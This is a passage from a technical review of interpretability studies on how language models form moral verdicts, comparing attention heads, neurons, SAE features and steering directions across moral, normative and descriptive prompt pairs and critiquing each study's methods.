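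The moral pairs that remained had an average moral rating of 2.8, against 0.2 for the normative pairs, and 61 of the 107 normative pairs got a moral rating of zero from every annotator. This makes the normative pairs a good control, although five lay annotators are a small panel. The rating form defined the moral standard as "effects on other people", so the results may not carry over to moral views that also condemn acts without a victim.

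Each pair followed the same two opening sentences, about the beach and the flat tire, and appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone. Removing "morally" tests whether the heads respond to that word, and comparing moral with normative pairs tests whether they respond to moral content.

### The same share for moral and other norms

The main measure is a ratio calculated separately for each model:

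ρ = average share of the ten heads on moral pairs / average share of the ten heads on normative pairs

If the ten heads account for 11% of the total effect on moral pairs and 10% on normative pairs (invented figures), ρ is 1.10. Liga and colleagues averaged ρ across the 14 models using a geometric mean, so a model at 2 and a model at 0.5 would average to 1. Before running any model on these pairs, they decided that a confidence interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 would count as no meaningful preference for either kind of pair, and one entirely above 1.5 as a strong preference for moral pairs.

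With "morally" in the prompt, the combined ratio was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without it, the ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Both intervals are inside the range the researchers had set. The second also excludes 1, but the heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs, whereas the content reading predicts a larger one.

The located heads also do more than respond to the word "morally". When the prompt lacked that word, they still carried 4.4 times the share of ten random heads on moral pairs and 4.9 times on normative pairs. They also kept a large share when "socially" replaced "morally".

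Models separate the two versions of a moral pair more sharply than those of a normative pair. With "morally", the median gap was 1.00 on moral pairs and 0.69 on normative pairs. Among pairs with similar gaps, the ratio was still 0.97 with "morally" and 0.88 without it, so the difference in gaps doesn't hide a preference for moral content.

The ratio depends somewhat on the wording of the prompt. Without the opening sentences, it was 1.12 before "is morally", 1.14 before "is ethically" and 1.08 before "is socially". When the prompt was a question about whether the act was good or bad, it fell to 0.86 (measured in log-odds). All these combined ratios have intervals between 0.8 and 1.25, so the small leanings towards or away from moral pairs seem to reflect the prompt more than a stable property of the heads.

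The evidence about any single model is weaker. Individual models' ratios were between 0.83 and 1.22 with "morally" and between 0.70 and 1.08 without it. A model's own interval was entirely within the range for only 8 of the 14 models with the word and 5 without it. The intervals around the combined ratios account for uncertainty about the choice of pairs but not the choice of models, so they don't show how a model outside these 14 would behave.

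Ablation leads to the same conclusion. Removing the located heads cut the gap on moral pairs by a median of 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it, and cut the gap on normative pairs by 28% and 21%. With the word, normative pairs lost a significantly larger fraction of their gap than moral pairs in seven models, and the reverse held in none. Without the word, normative pairs lost more in five models and moral pairs in two. If only moral verdicts depended on these heads, removing them would have left the verdicts on tents and hedges intact.

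### Conduct, people and things

These results favour the conduct reading over the other two, but the descriptive pairs complicate it. As that reading predicts, the located heads' share was about a fifth larger on normative than on descriptive pairs. Their share on descriptive pairs was still more than four times that of random heads, even though these pairs, such as the one about a harvest after steady rain, don't involve anyone's conduct. Ablation also cut the gap on descriptive pairs by a median of 25% with "morally" and 14% without it.

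Even the extra fifth may have nothing to do with conduct. All 40 descriptive pairs are noun phrases about things, while the moral and normative pairs describe what somebody does. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 66 more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". The new pairs used the same sentence templates as the moral and normative ones. Three language models checked the 66 pairs in place of the annotators, and 58 passed.

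| Ratio of the located heads' shares | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral / normative | 1.00 [0.92, 1.07] | 0.90 [0.84, 0.96] |
| Moral / descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 [1.11, 1.26] | 1.09 [1.02, 1.16] |
| Normative / descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 [1.13, 1.26] | 1.21 [1.14, 1.28] |
| Normative / descriptive, about a person | 1.11 [1.04, 1.19] | 1.00 [0.92, 1.09] |
| Descriptive, about a person / about a thing | 1.08 [1.01, 1.15] | 1.22 [1.11, 1.32] |

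The brackets give 97.5% intervals in the first row and 95% intervals in the others.

Without "morally", the heads had the same share on raffles as on normative pairs, so the whole difference was between phrases about people and phrases about things. With "morally", about half of the difference remained. This may be because "morally" makes sense after a description of someone's conduct but not after news of a lost raffle, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

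The 58 pairs also have limits. "Winning a raffle" is a verb phrase and "a harvest" is a noun phrase, so the heads could be responding to grammar instead of the presence of a person. The language models used as checkers were also lenient, since their ratings of the original candidates would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators rejected. Still, if the located heads were specialised in judging conduct, their share should have been clearly smaller for raffles than for rude guests, and it wasn't when the word "morally" was absent. The heads are better described as part of a general circuit for evaluation, which also handles good and bad luck.

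### Choosing heads the other way round

The original search compared moral pairs with descriptive ones, so it could have missed heads that distinguish moral pairs from other norms. Searching for such heads directly is risky, because heads chosen on one set of sentences tend to have a larger share on new sentences from that set, regardless of what they respond to.

The pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, which compared the original moral pairs with 81 normative ones, shows how misleading this can be, because 210 of the model's 512 heads had a significantly larger share on the moral pairs. The top located head's share was 2.4 times as large on moral as on normative pairs, but the researchers had chosen that head on the same moral pairs, and the two versions of the normative pairs differed by more words than those of the moral pairs. When they tested each model's top head on the new, matched pairs, the combined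 ratio was only 1.12 with "morally" and 0.95 without it.

To measure how much of a preference comes from selection alone, the researchers chose ten heads on a random half of the new moral pairs and calculated the moral-to-normative ratio on held-out pairs. They then chose ten heads on half of the normative pairs and calculated the normative-to-moral ratio on held-out pairs. They repeated this for 200 random splits. If both ratios were 1.3 (an invented figure), that would only show that the two sets differ. Evidence for moral heads would require the moral-to-normative ratio to be clearly higher than the other.

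| Prompt | Heads chosen on moral pairs: moral / normative | Heads chosen on normative pairs: normative / moral |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, "is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Opening sentences, "is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "is morally" alone | 1.18 | 0.93 |

In the last row, the heads chosen on moral pairs do have an advantage, which is the best evidence in these experiments for the content reading. But it disappears when the prompt opens with the two sentences about a beach and a tire, and in the prompts without "morally" the heads chosen on normative pairs have the advantage instead. The advantage of a specialised moral component should not depend on whether those two sentences are present.

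Liga and colleagues also searched more aggressively for the ten heads whose moral share most exceeds their normative share. On held-out pairs, the ratio of moral to normative share for these heads ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 across models and prompts. But when they chose heads to distinguish two kinds of norm from the other two, for example prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence, the corresponding ratios ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Heads chosen for morality therefore separate it from other norms no better than heads chosen for some of those other norms separate them from the rest.

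### Recognising a moral matter and using that fact

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models treated all the pairs alike because they can't tell a moral matter from a breach of etiquette. They ended each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words that name standards, such as "ethics", "safety", "politeness", "beauty" and "evidence". When the prompts began with five example sentences, one for each standard, the most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92% of prompts across the 14 models. Without the examples, it matched for 54 to 76%, and guessing would give 20%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, scored 84% with the examples.

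This information also passes through the located heads. A linear classifier trained on their combined output identified the right standard with a median accuracy of 83% when the prompt didn't include "morally". A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads reached the same accuracy, so the located heads have no special role in representing the category. The presence of this information in the heads doesn't show that it affects the answer.

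To find out whether the category affects the verdict, the researchers used a Jacobian lens in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens estimates how a small change to the hidden state at one layer would change the scores of possible next words after passing through the remaining layers. Those layers aren't linear, so the lens replaces them with a matrix J of the average rates at which each number in the final hidden state changes with each number in the earlier one. The researchers calculated these averages over ordinary text.

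The lens makes it possible to look for a moral category even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. When the prompt ended in just "is", the estimated probability of moral words at the best layer was higher for a random moral pair than for a random normative pair 95 to 99% of the time.

The lens also provides a direction that the researchers can remove. Each word has an output vector, which the model uses to turn the final hidden state into that word's score. If u(moral) combines the vectors of the moral words and u(other) those of the words for the other standards, then, leaving out a scaling factor, the category direction is

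d = Jᵀ (u(moral) − u(other))

Moving the hidden state along d makes moral words more likely relative to words for the other standards. To remove this information from a hidden state h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h·d / d·d) d

If h were the two numbers (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), removing the direction would give (0, 4), while reversing it would give (−3, 4). Liga and colleagues removed the direction at the last token, one layer at a time. They also tried reversing it and replacing it with the direction for safety words. Because they built d from vocabulary and ordinary text, they couldn't have accidentally fitted it to the moral pairs.

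When the prompt didn't include "morally", these changes reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 8% in most models. In instruction-tuned Gemma-2B they reduced it by 9 to 11%, or by 19% with the direction reversed. The gap on descriptive pairs fell by at most 2%, and the gap on normative pairs either fell about half as much as on moral pairs or didn't fall at all. The reduction was specific to moral pairs in seven of the eight models, all except base Llama-3.2-1B. With "morally" in the prompt, it was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

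A direction built from the positive and negative answer words had a far larger effect than the category direction. Reversing it three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B, with "morally" in the prompt, reversed the model's preference on moral, normative and descriptive pairs alike. Because the method can change a verdict completely, the category direction's effect of only a few per cent is more informative. The category does affect the moral verdict, but the verdict mostly doesn't depend on it, at least not through the category direction.

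Recognising that something is a moral matter is a different task from using that fact to judge it. A model can judge both mocking a crying child and hacking at a hedge to be bad from the words "mocking" and "hacking", without using the fact that only the first is a moral matter. The distinction can still help predict text, because a passage about cruelty will continue differently from one about gardening. Training on text prediction could therefore lead a model to represent the distinction even if it rarely changed a verdict.

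Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios in which only the person at risk changes. By their definition, driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while driving off without fastening "your own seatbelt" is a prudential one. In the median model, the moral words were more probable for the moral scenario in 84% of the 35 pairs, so the models aren't just recognising topics such as violence or theft. In the eight smaller models, the located heads had about the same share on both scenarios, with ratios from 0.91 to 1.16.

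The verdicts differed in some cases. On the 23 twins that passed a check by language models, the gap was significantly larger for the moral scenario in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never significantly smaller. Some models therefore judge harm to others more strongly than the same harm to oneself, although the located heads' share doesn't reflect this.

### What could overturn the result

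The most serious limitation is that patching misses components that respond to what both versions of a pair share. The search could therefore have missed a head that only marks the question as moral, even if moral verdicts depended on that head. Removing the category direction partly addresses this, but it was tested only in models of up to 3 billion parameters, at the last token and at one layer at a time. If a model carries the category in several directions or at several tokens, removing one direction would understate how much the verdict depends on the category.

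The pairs also contain few real conflicts between standards. In each pair, at least four of five people agreed on the better version, and the annotators' rules removed pairs in which another standard seemed as important as the intended one. This was necessary for a clean comparison, but moral considerations may need separate processing when they compete with other standards. A person might have to be rude to stop a bully, or risk their own safety to help a stranger. A model that handles mocking and bad gardening with the same heads might use additional components to decide whether morality should override manners or self-interest. Testing this would require scenarios in which the standards favour different acts.

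The answer words may also hide a difference between moral judgments and other evaluations. "Good" and "wrong" suit nearly every standard, so it isn't surprising that verdicts that use them share components. Because people call bad manners bad too, psychologists in Turiel's tradition also ask whether an act would be wrong everywhere and why. A model could use one evaluation circuit for "bad" and still distinguish moral rules from manners when asked whether a host could permit the act. None of the experiments with the located heads included that kind of question.

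The prompts to the instruction-tuned models had no chat formatting, so the ratios describe how these models complete sentences and may not hold when they answer someone who asks for advice. Even switching to the A/B format made the located heads' importance vary much more between models, which gives some reason for caution.

The largest models had 14 billion parameters. With "is morally" and no opening sentences, the ratio was 1.21 to 1.27 in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and 1.15 or below in nine of the ten other models. With the opening sentences, the ratio in those four models ranged from 0.83 to 1.22, so this isn't a reliable trend towards specialised moral heads. But it does mean that the result can't simply be extended to much larger models. Repeating the comparison in models of 70 billion parameters or more would test whether it holds there.

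## Neurons, features and directions linked to moral judgement

The ten located heads leave most of a moral verdict unexplained. Feed-forward neurons and SAE features could explain some of the rest, and several studies claim to have found moral ones. They usually call a neuron or feature moral if its activity differs between moral text and either immoral or neutral text.

This is weak evidence, because texts that differ morally also differ in other ways. "She helped the old man" and "She robbed the old man" differ in mood and in whether a crime occurs, and a neuron that tracks either difference would be classed as moral. Comparing moral sentences with neutral ones doesn't solve the problem, since a neuron that responds to people but not to the weather will also separate the two. Of the earlier studies that Liga and colleagues review, only one compared moral content with another kind of norm.

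### Switching neurons off

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) wrote pairs of statements that express opposite views on care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. One pair contrasts "One should always come to the aid of a stranger in distress" with "It's acceptable to ignore a stranger's suffering if it doesn't affect you". They typically counted a neuron as moral if it was more active on the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of pairs and the difference in activity was at least 0.005.

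A neuron can easily pass the first threshold by chance. If there were 100 pairs, a neuron unrelated to morality would have an 18% chance of being more active on the moral statement in at least 55 of them, and a 3% chance in at least 60. In a model with 100,000 neurons, about 18,000 would pass a threshold of 55 pairs and about 3,000 a threshold of 60, before excluding those whose differences are too small. The two statements in the example also share few words, so a neuron could separate them by responding to "acceptable" or "ignore".

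To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers set the neurons' activity to zero, let the model write a response and scored it with a linear probe for moral content. Some models wrote less empathetic text when neurons linked to care were turned off. Increasing the activity of some of these neurons occasionally made the text more empathetic. The project's blog post does not report how large these effects were. A lower probe score shows only that the response contains less moral language. A model could write less warmly about a stranger in distress and still give the verdict that ignoring them is wrong.

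Zeroing some of the sanctity neurons made the text less coherent, because these neurons also helped with punctuation and sentence structure. General damage to a model's writing could also lower the probe score. Ruling this out would require a comparison with zeroing random neurons, but the blog post doesn't describe one.

### Steering with a few neurons

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tried to change verdicts by steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 284 minimal pairs, many of them rewordings of the same few contrasts, such as lying to save lives and lying to save face. For each pair, they calculated how a feed-forward layer's output at the last token differed between the two prompts. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model processed one of the prompts:

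steered output = output + α · s · σ · v

Here v is the difference scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the output, and α is the strength. The sign s is +1 or −1, whichever makes a small trial push favour permissive words such as "acceptable".

The researchers first steered ten layers at once. They counted a pair as a success if the logit difference between permissive and restrictive words moved in the expected direction by more than 0.078, a threshold larger than 95% of the changes they saw on neutral prompts. At the best steering strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20%) succeeded.

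They then pushed only a few numbers, which they call neurons, in the outputs of layers 28 and 31. They chose the ones that differed most between the two prompts. With five neurons per layer, all 284 pairs "flipped", and all flipped back when they reversed the push. With one neuron per layer, 89% flipped.

This is weaker evidence for a handful of moral neurons than it sounds, because a change of only 0.039 in the logit difference counted as a flip. If a model were undecided between "acceptable" and "wrong", such a change would shift the odds from 50:50 to about 51:49. The model already favoured the permissive words on 253 of the 284 prompts, so most of the flips towards permissiveness can't have changed the verdict.

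The jump from 20% to 100% doesn't show that the verdict is concentrated in a few neurons either. By the paper's formulas, the ten-layer version moved each layer's output by about 0.4σ, while pushing five neurons moved it by about 2.7σ. The threshold for neurons was also half as high.

Because Liga and Yu chose each neuron's sign so that the push would have the intended effect, almost any neuron with some influence on the answer words might have passed the test. A small push the other way would then have the opposite effect. Testing random neurons would show whether the chosen ones are special, but Liga and Yu left that to future work.

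They did check whether steering ten layers changed the model's continuations of neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and found no change in any of the 852 comparisons. However, a continuation changes only when a different word becomes the most probable one, so this check would miss most shifts as small as those that counted as flips.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues searched for moral features with 14 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from seven of their 14 models. They looked for features whose activity differs more within moral pairs than within neutral pairs, and found 37 to 222 in each SAE. When they replaced the neutral pairs with pairs about other norms, they found 16 to 124. With equal sample sizes and effect sizes, the first search found 3.9 to 18.4 times as many features as the second.

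One might conclude that most of these features detect norms in general, since such features would stand out against neutral pairs but not against pairs about other norms. But the moral pairs and the pairs about other norms also shared the ending "is morally", while the neutral pairs ended in phrases such as "is typically". A feature that is active only after "morally" can't change within a neutral pair, so it would show the same pattern. Liga and colleagues therefore exchanged the last words in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activity of the 91 features they had found at layer 7:

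| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other norms | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | "typically" or similar | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

Neutral prompts ending in "morally" activated the features about two thirds as much as moral prompts did, and moral prompts ending in "typically" hardly activated them.

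The 227 validated pairs gave the same result. If the features responded to moral content, their activity on descriptive pairs should be a small fraction of their activity on moral pairs. With "morally" in both, the ratio was 0.70 to 0.99 across the 14 SAEs, so a phrase about a rainy season's harvest activated the features almost as much as a phrase about cruelty. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral pairs, activity fell to between 1 and 33% of its original level. When they replaced it with another word, activity was typically about four fifths of the original level for "ethically", half for "socially" and a third for "logically". Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" had almost no effect, so the features respond to the word at the position where the SAE reads the hidden state.

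Some features do respond more strongly to moral content. Liga and colleagues found smaller sets of features by comparing moral pairs with other norms, and these sets were much less active on descriptive pairs, with ratios of 0.09 to 0.40 in 11 SAEs. On the new pairs, they also checked whether more features separate moral pairs from other norms than separate two kinds of norm from the other two. This was true in 12 of the 14 SAEs when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it didn't.

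Many of the features that separate moral pairs from other norms respond to words such as "stealing" or "child", or to punctuation, and only a few respond to abstract ideas such as injustice. To measure the features' effect, the researchers chose them using half of the pairs and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. When the prompt did not include "morally", removing the features reduced the gap on moral pairs by 5 to 10% in 4 of the 10 SAEs tested, with little or no effect on other pairs.

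The SAEs may also miss moral features altogether, because they capture little of the difference within a pair. If d is the difference between the two hidden states and d̂ is the difference between the SAE's reconstructions of them, the captured part is

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

R² is 0 if the two reconstructions are identical, and it can be negative. For example, if d is (1, 0) and d̂ is (0, 0.5), the squared error is 1.25 and R² is −0.25, so assuming no difference would have been more accurate. With "morally" in the prompt, the average R² on the new pairs was negative in 13 of the 14 SAEs. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. Features can therefore show what an SAE picks up, but the absence of a moral feature is weak evidence about the model.

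### Neurons chosen against other norms

Liga and colleagues also tested single neurons. In each model, tens of thousands of neurons respond differently to moral pairs than to pairs about other norms, but the count alone means little because the pairs also differ in topic. They therefore used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons in each layer that best separated the two groups, then mean-ablated those neurons on the other half. This amounts to 800 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

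The removal weakened only the moral verdicts in four models, all of them Llama models, and only when the prompt didn't include "morally":

| Change in the gap | Moral | Other norms | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9% | −1% | +2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8% | −2% | +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | 0% | +1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9% | +1% | +1% |

Even these neurons are probably not specific to morality. Liga and colleagues also tested the models without them on the pairs of scenarios that differ only in who is at risk, such as the seatbelt pair. Removing the neurons weakened the verdicts on both versions. The verdicts on the moral version weakened more only in the two 8B models, by just one or two percentage points. The neurons seem to respond more to situations such as driving without a seatbelt than to whether somebody else is in danger.

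### One direction for every verdict

The neurons that shift most consistently when an act becomes unacceptable are mostly the same for moral and other norms. In the late layers of every model, their average shifts on the moral pairs and on the other pairs correlated at 0.70 to 0.94.

Liga and colleagues turned this common pattern into a steering direction. Using pairs about other norms, they subtracted the average hidden state of the worse versions from that of the better versions. They then tested the direction on pairs not used to calculate it, adding it to the hidden state at the last token, three quarters of the way through the model. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike, with and without "morally". The increase was 40 to 240% of a pair's gap, so for a gap of 0.50, each version's score rose by 0.20 to 1.20.

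A direction calculated from moral pairs alone would have been similar. Its cosine similarity with the direction from other norms was 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

The researchers also tested the direction from other normative phrases to moral phrases. Adding it made the models more likely to describe something as a matter of morality. But when the prompt asked for an evaluation, adding the direction lowered the scores of every kind of phrase, including those unrelated to morality.

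The shared direction raises the scores of both "mocking a crying child" and "comforting a crying child". It pushes the model towards approval in general, so we learn little from it about how the model distinguishes the two acts.

### Directions for moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent different kinds of moral concern. They classified these concerns using Moral Foundations Theory, which distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

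The researchers started from a published set of short scenarios and had a language model write more, which human experts reviewed. This gave them a little over 200 scenarios for each foundation and for breaches of social norms. To get a direction for care, for example, they calculated

v(care) = average hidden state for care − average hidden state for social norms

They also calculated directions that contrast one moral foundation with the others. To test the directions on ordinary language, they measured how strongly the hidden states of human-labelled Reddit posts pointed along each one. In the seven base models, the separation from the social-norm baseline was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer for each foundation. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.71 would mean a random post about the foundation scored higher than a random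 comparison text 69% of the time. The directions clearly contain information about the foundations, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

Some of that information could be about tone. The scenarios about loyalty were more positive on average than those about social norms, and the scenarios about authority were more negative. A single difference in sentiment therefore can't explain all five directions, though sentiment could contribute to individual ones.

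In four models, the researchers compared the directions with SAE features at every fourth layer and found no common moral layer. The match was closest around layers 15 to 19 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, in the early and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in the final layers of Qwen3-30B. Some features covered only part of a moral foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, separate care features tracked physical suffering and emotional distress.

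To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden state at the last token while the model answered a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation changed almost linearly with the strength of steering at the best layer. Steering also changed answers about personal values and political views in ways that matched known patterns in people, such as the link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

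In a further test, they added the ten SAE features most similar to each direction. In 17 of 20 cases across four models, the effect was at least as large as that of the direction itself. This is only partly independent evidence, because features chosen for their similarity to a direction will add up to roughly the same direction.

Yu and colleagues conclude that moral concepts in these models are "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled". They also see the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations and doesn't reduce to harm. That inference is doubtful, because researchers could calculate separate directions for almost any two topics, such as cooking and gardening, and this wouldn't show that the topics are basic categories of thought.

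These results are compatible with a shared evaluation direction, because a model can have separate directions for cruelty and disloyalty and still use the same direction to classify both as wrong. The social-norm scenarios also describe violations, so the contrast between care and social norms is mainly about the kind of violation rather than whether an act is acceptable. The steering tests measured agreement with questionnaire items rather than verdicts on particular acts.

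### Lists of active neurons

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which neurons were unusually active on 54 moral prompts, but did not alter any neurons. Thirty-one of the prompts were new variants of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means that one other person dies. Some variants changed how to stop or divert the trolley, and others changed who the people were. The researchers used Transluce, a platform that automatically describes what each neuron responds to, and counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "moral", "duty" or "harm". They excluded 88 neurons that matched for irrelevant reasons.

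Only about 5% of the listed neurons counted as ethical by this rule. Transluce also groups neurons with similar descriptions, and groups about settings such as medicine, law or railways had two to three times as many members as groups about ethics. About 60% of the members were in groups that fitted neither label, and the ratio depends on the word lists, so these counts don't establish that the model responds more to the topic than to the moral question. The list for settings also matched parts of words, so "rail" would count a group about trailers.

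When the neurons are ranked by activity, however, ethical neurons tend to appear near the top in the 31 trolley variants. The first ethical neuron was typically third, compared with ninth in the other prompts, and ethical neurons were about four times as common in the top ten as in the whole list. Much of this is due to one neuron, described as responding to ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism. If that neuron is not counted as ethical, the first ethical neuron is typically sixth or seventh, and ethical neurons are only about twice as common in the top ten as in the whole list.

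Neither result shows which neurons the verdict depends on. A neuron that responds to railways may carry the information that five people are on the track, which any sensible verdict needs. Other highly active neurons may have no effect on the verdict. In 25 of the 31 trolley variants, the five most active neurons without an ethical label included one for the letter sequences "Bar re" and "Bar ra". The activity scores compare each neuron with its own usual extremes, so they measure how unusual its activity is, not how much it influences the answer.

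The lists also don't separate neurons involved in the verdict from those involved in the rationale. Transluce measured activity over the whole conversation, including the model's response, and the exported data don't show which token activated a neuron. A neuron linked to ethics could rank highly because the model wrote "utilitarian" in its rationale, even if it had nothing to do with the verdict.

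Dasdan and colleagues collected verdicts on the 31 trolley variants. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in 1 and made no clear recommendation in 11. But the researchers obtained the verdicts and the neuron lists from separate runs, one of each per prompt, so they couldn't link particular neurons to particular verdicts. They make no causal claim and say that testing whether the leading neurons influence moral judgements would require interventions.

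### Why a steering direction doesn't locate a verdict

It would be a mistake to infer from successful steering that a verdict is stored in one place. In the last layer, a direction that changes the verdict exists in any model. Let h be the final hidden state and let u(good) and u(bad) be the output vectors of the two words. Leaving out a normalisation step, the difference between the two scores is

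h · d, where d = u(good) − u(bad)

Adding αd to h raises this difference by α‖d‖², so steering would work equally well whether ten heads produced h or thousands of neurons in every layer did.

Steering at an earlier layer is more informative, because the remaining layers have to pass the change on to the answer. Steering along the shared direction changes the verdict even at three quarters of the model's depth. This doesn't show that the verdict was computed there, because a direction can involve all of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, and every head and neuron up to that point can contribute to it.

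Removing components is a better test of where a verdict comes from, and the effects are much smaller. Removing the features or neurons that best separate moral pairs from other norms typically weakens a moral verdict by 5 to 10%, and only in some models. These figures may be too low, since SAEs miss much of the difference within a pair and other components may compensate for the missing neurons. Still, they suggest that many components contribute to a common evaluation, and that information about the kind of norm has only a small influence on it.

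A more direct way to measure localisation would be to calculate how much each head and neuron contributes to the shared direction when the model runs without steering. If a few dozen components supplied most of the difference between "comforting" and "mocking" along that direction, the verdict would be localised, even though the direction involves the whole hidden state. The verdict would be spread across the model if thousands of components each supplied a small part, which is also compatible with the steering result.

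## At which layers a verdict forms, and what instruction tuning changes

A model gives its verdict at the last token of the prompt, but the verdict depends on earlier words such as "comforting" or "mocking". Liga and colleagues measured the depth at which information from these words reaches the last token. They patched the last token's hidden state from the better version of each pair into the worse one, one layer at a time, and recorded how much of the gap between the two this restored. In the median model, the patch first restored half of the gap at 0.53 of the model's depth when the prompt ended in "is" and at 0.67 when it ended in "is morally". In a model with 32 layers, these are roughly layers 17 and 21. Individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.63 without "morally" and from 0.48 to 0.80 with it.

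Copying the hidden state of the changed word instead showed the opposite pattern. On moral pairs, it restored at least half of the gap up to about a quarter of the model's depth, and less after that, because the hidden states of later tokens already reflected the difference between "comforting" and "mocking". The attention layers contributed most at about 40% of the depth, which fits with information moving from the phrase to the last token around there.

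Moral verdicts form at about the same layer as verdicts about other norms. Without the word "morally", the halfway layer was the same for both kinds of pair in 11 of the 14 models. With it, the layer was the same in 7 models and differed by one layer in 6 others. This test wouldn't detect a separate moral computation that took place in the same layers.

The experiment doesn't explain why "morally" delays the verdict. The last token differs between the two prompts, so the model may have to process "morally" before combining it with the act.

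These results show only how much information has reached the last token by layer 17. They don't show that layer 17 makes the judgement, and steering at a middle layer has the same limitation.

### A change of framing that affects only the tuned model

Liga and colleagues compared different acts. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), submitted to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead compares different ways of telling the same event. It uses 100 dilemmas from the fictional series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty, and the condemning version describes how the family he served used him and left him behind.

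The researchers asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B a yes-or-no question about each text and scored the response as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The shift for a dilemma is the sympathetic text's score minus the condemning text's score.

| Gemma-3-4B, 100 dilemmas | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval | −0.09 to +0.16 | +9.48 to +14.82 |
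| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Highest alignment cosine (explained below) | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned model's score averaged about −12 on the condemning texts, an almost certain "No", and +0.10 on the sympathetic ones, close to undecided. The median shift was 6.83, so some dilemmas with very large shifts raise the average. The researchers also tested nine other tuned models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them shifted towards "Yes", by between 3.60 and 17.75 logits on average. They tested only one base model.

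The probes detected the framing in both versions of Gemma-3-4B with at least 85% accuracy at every layer. This includes the first few layers, where a model has done little processing of the text, so the probes may partly detect tone or vocabulary. *Shingeki no Features*, a project page about forty dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and the same family of models, reports a peak accuracy of 80% after controlling for writing style.

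The two texts differ in content as well as framing. In the door example, the sympathetic version is mostly about what the servant did, and the condemning version is mostly about what the family did to him. A question such as "Are these actions justified?" then refers to different actions, so different answers can be correct. In a control with ten dilemmas, where the texts matched in style, length and emotional vocabulary, the tuned model still shifted by 10.78 logits on average. All ten shifts were positive, but the sample is small.

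In 15 of the 17 dilemmas with a negative shift, the sympathetic version is narrated by the wrongdoer, for example a man who is about to kill most of humanity. Without these 15 dilemmas, the average shift rises to 15.22. The tuned model apparently doesn't follow the narrator's view when the act is clearly monstrous.

### What the alignment cosine measures

To find out whether the framing points towards "Yes" or "No", Konrad and colleagues compared two directions at each layer l:

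δ_frame(l) = average hidden state for sympathetic texts − average hidden state for condemning texts

δ_judge = u(Yes) − u(No)

Here u(Yes) and u(No) are the output vectors of the two words, and the hidden states are those of the last token. The alignment cosine is the cosine of the angle between the directions:

ρ(l) = δ_frame(l) · δ_judge / (‖δ_frame(l)‖ ‖δ_judge‖)

Suppose δ_judge is (1, 0). If δ_frame is (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, and the sympathetic framing makes "Yes" more likely. If δ_frame is (0, 5), the cosine is 0. A probe could still separate the two framings perfectly, but a model that answered directly from this layer would give both the same score.

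Hidden states in Gemma-3-4B consist of 2,560 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. In the base model, the cosine never went above about 0.05. In the tuned model, it also stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, then rose to 0.31 at layer 25 of 34 before falling.

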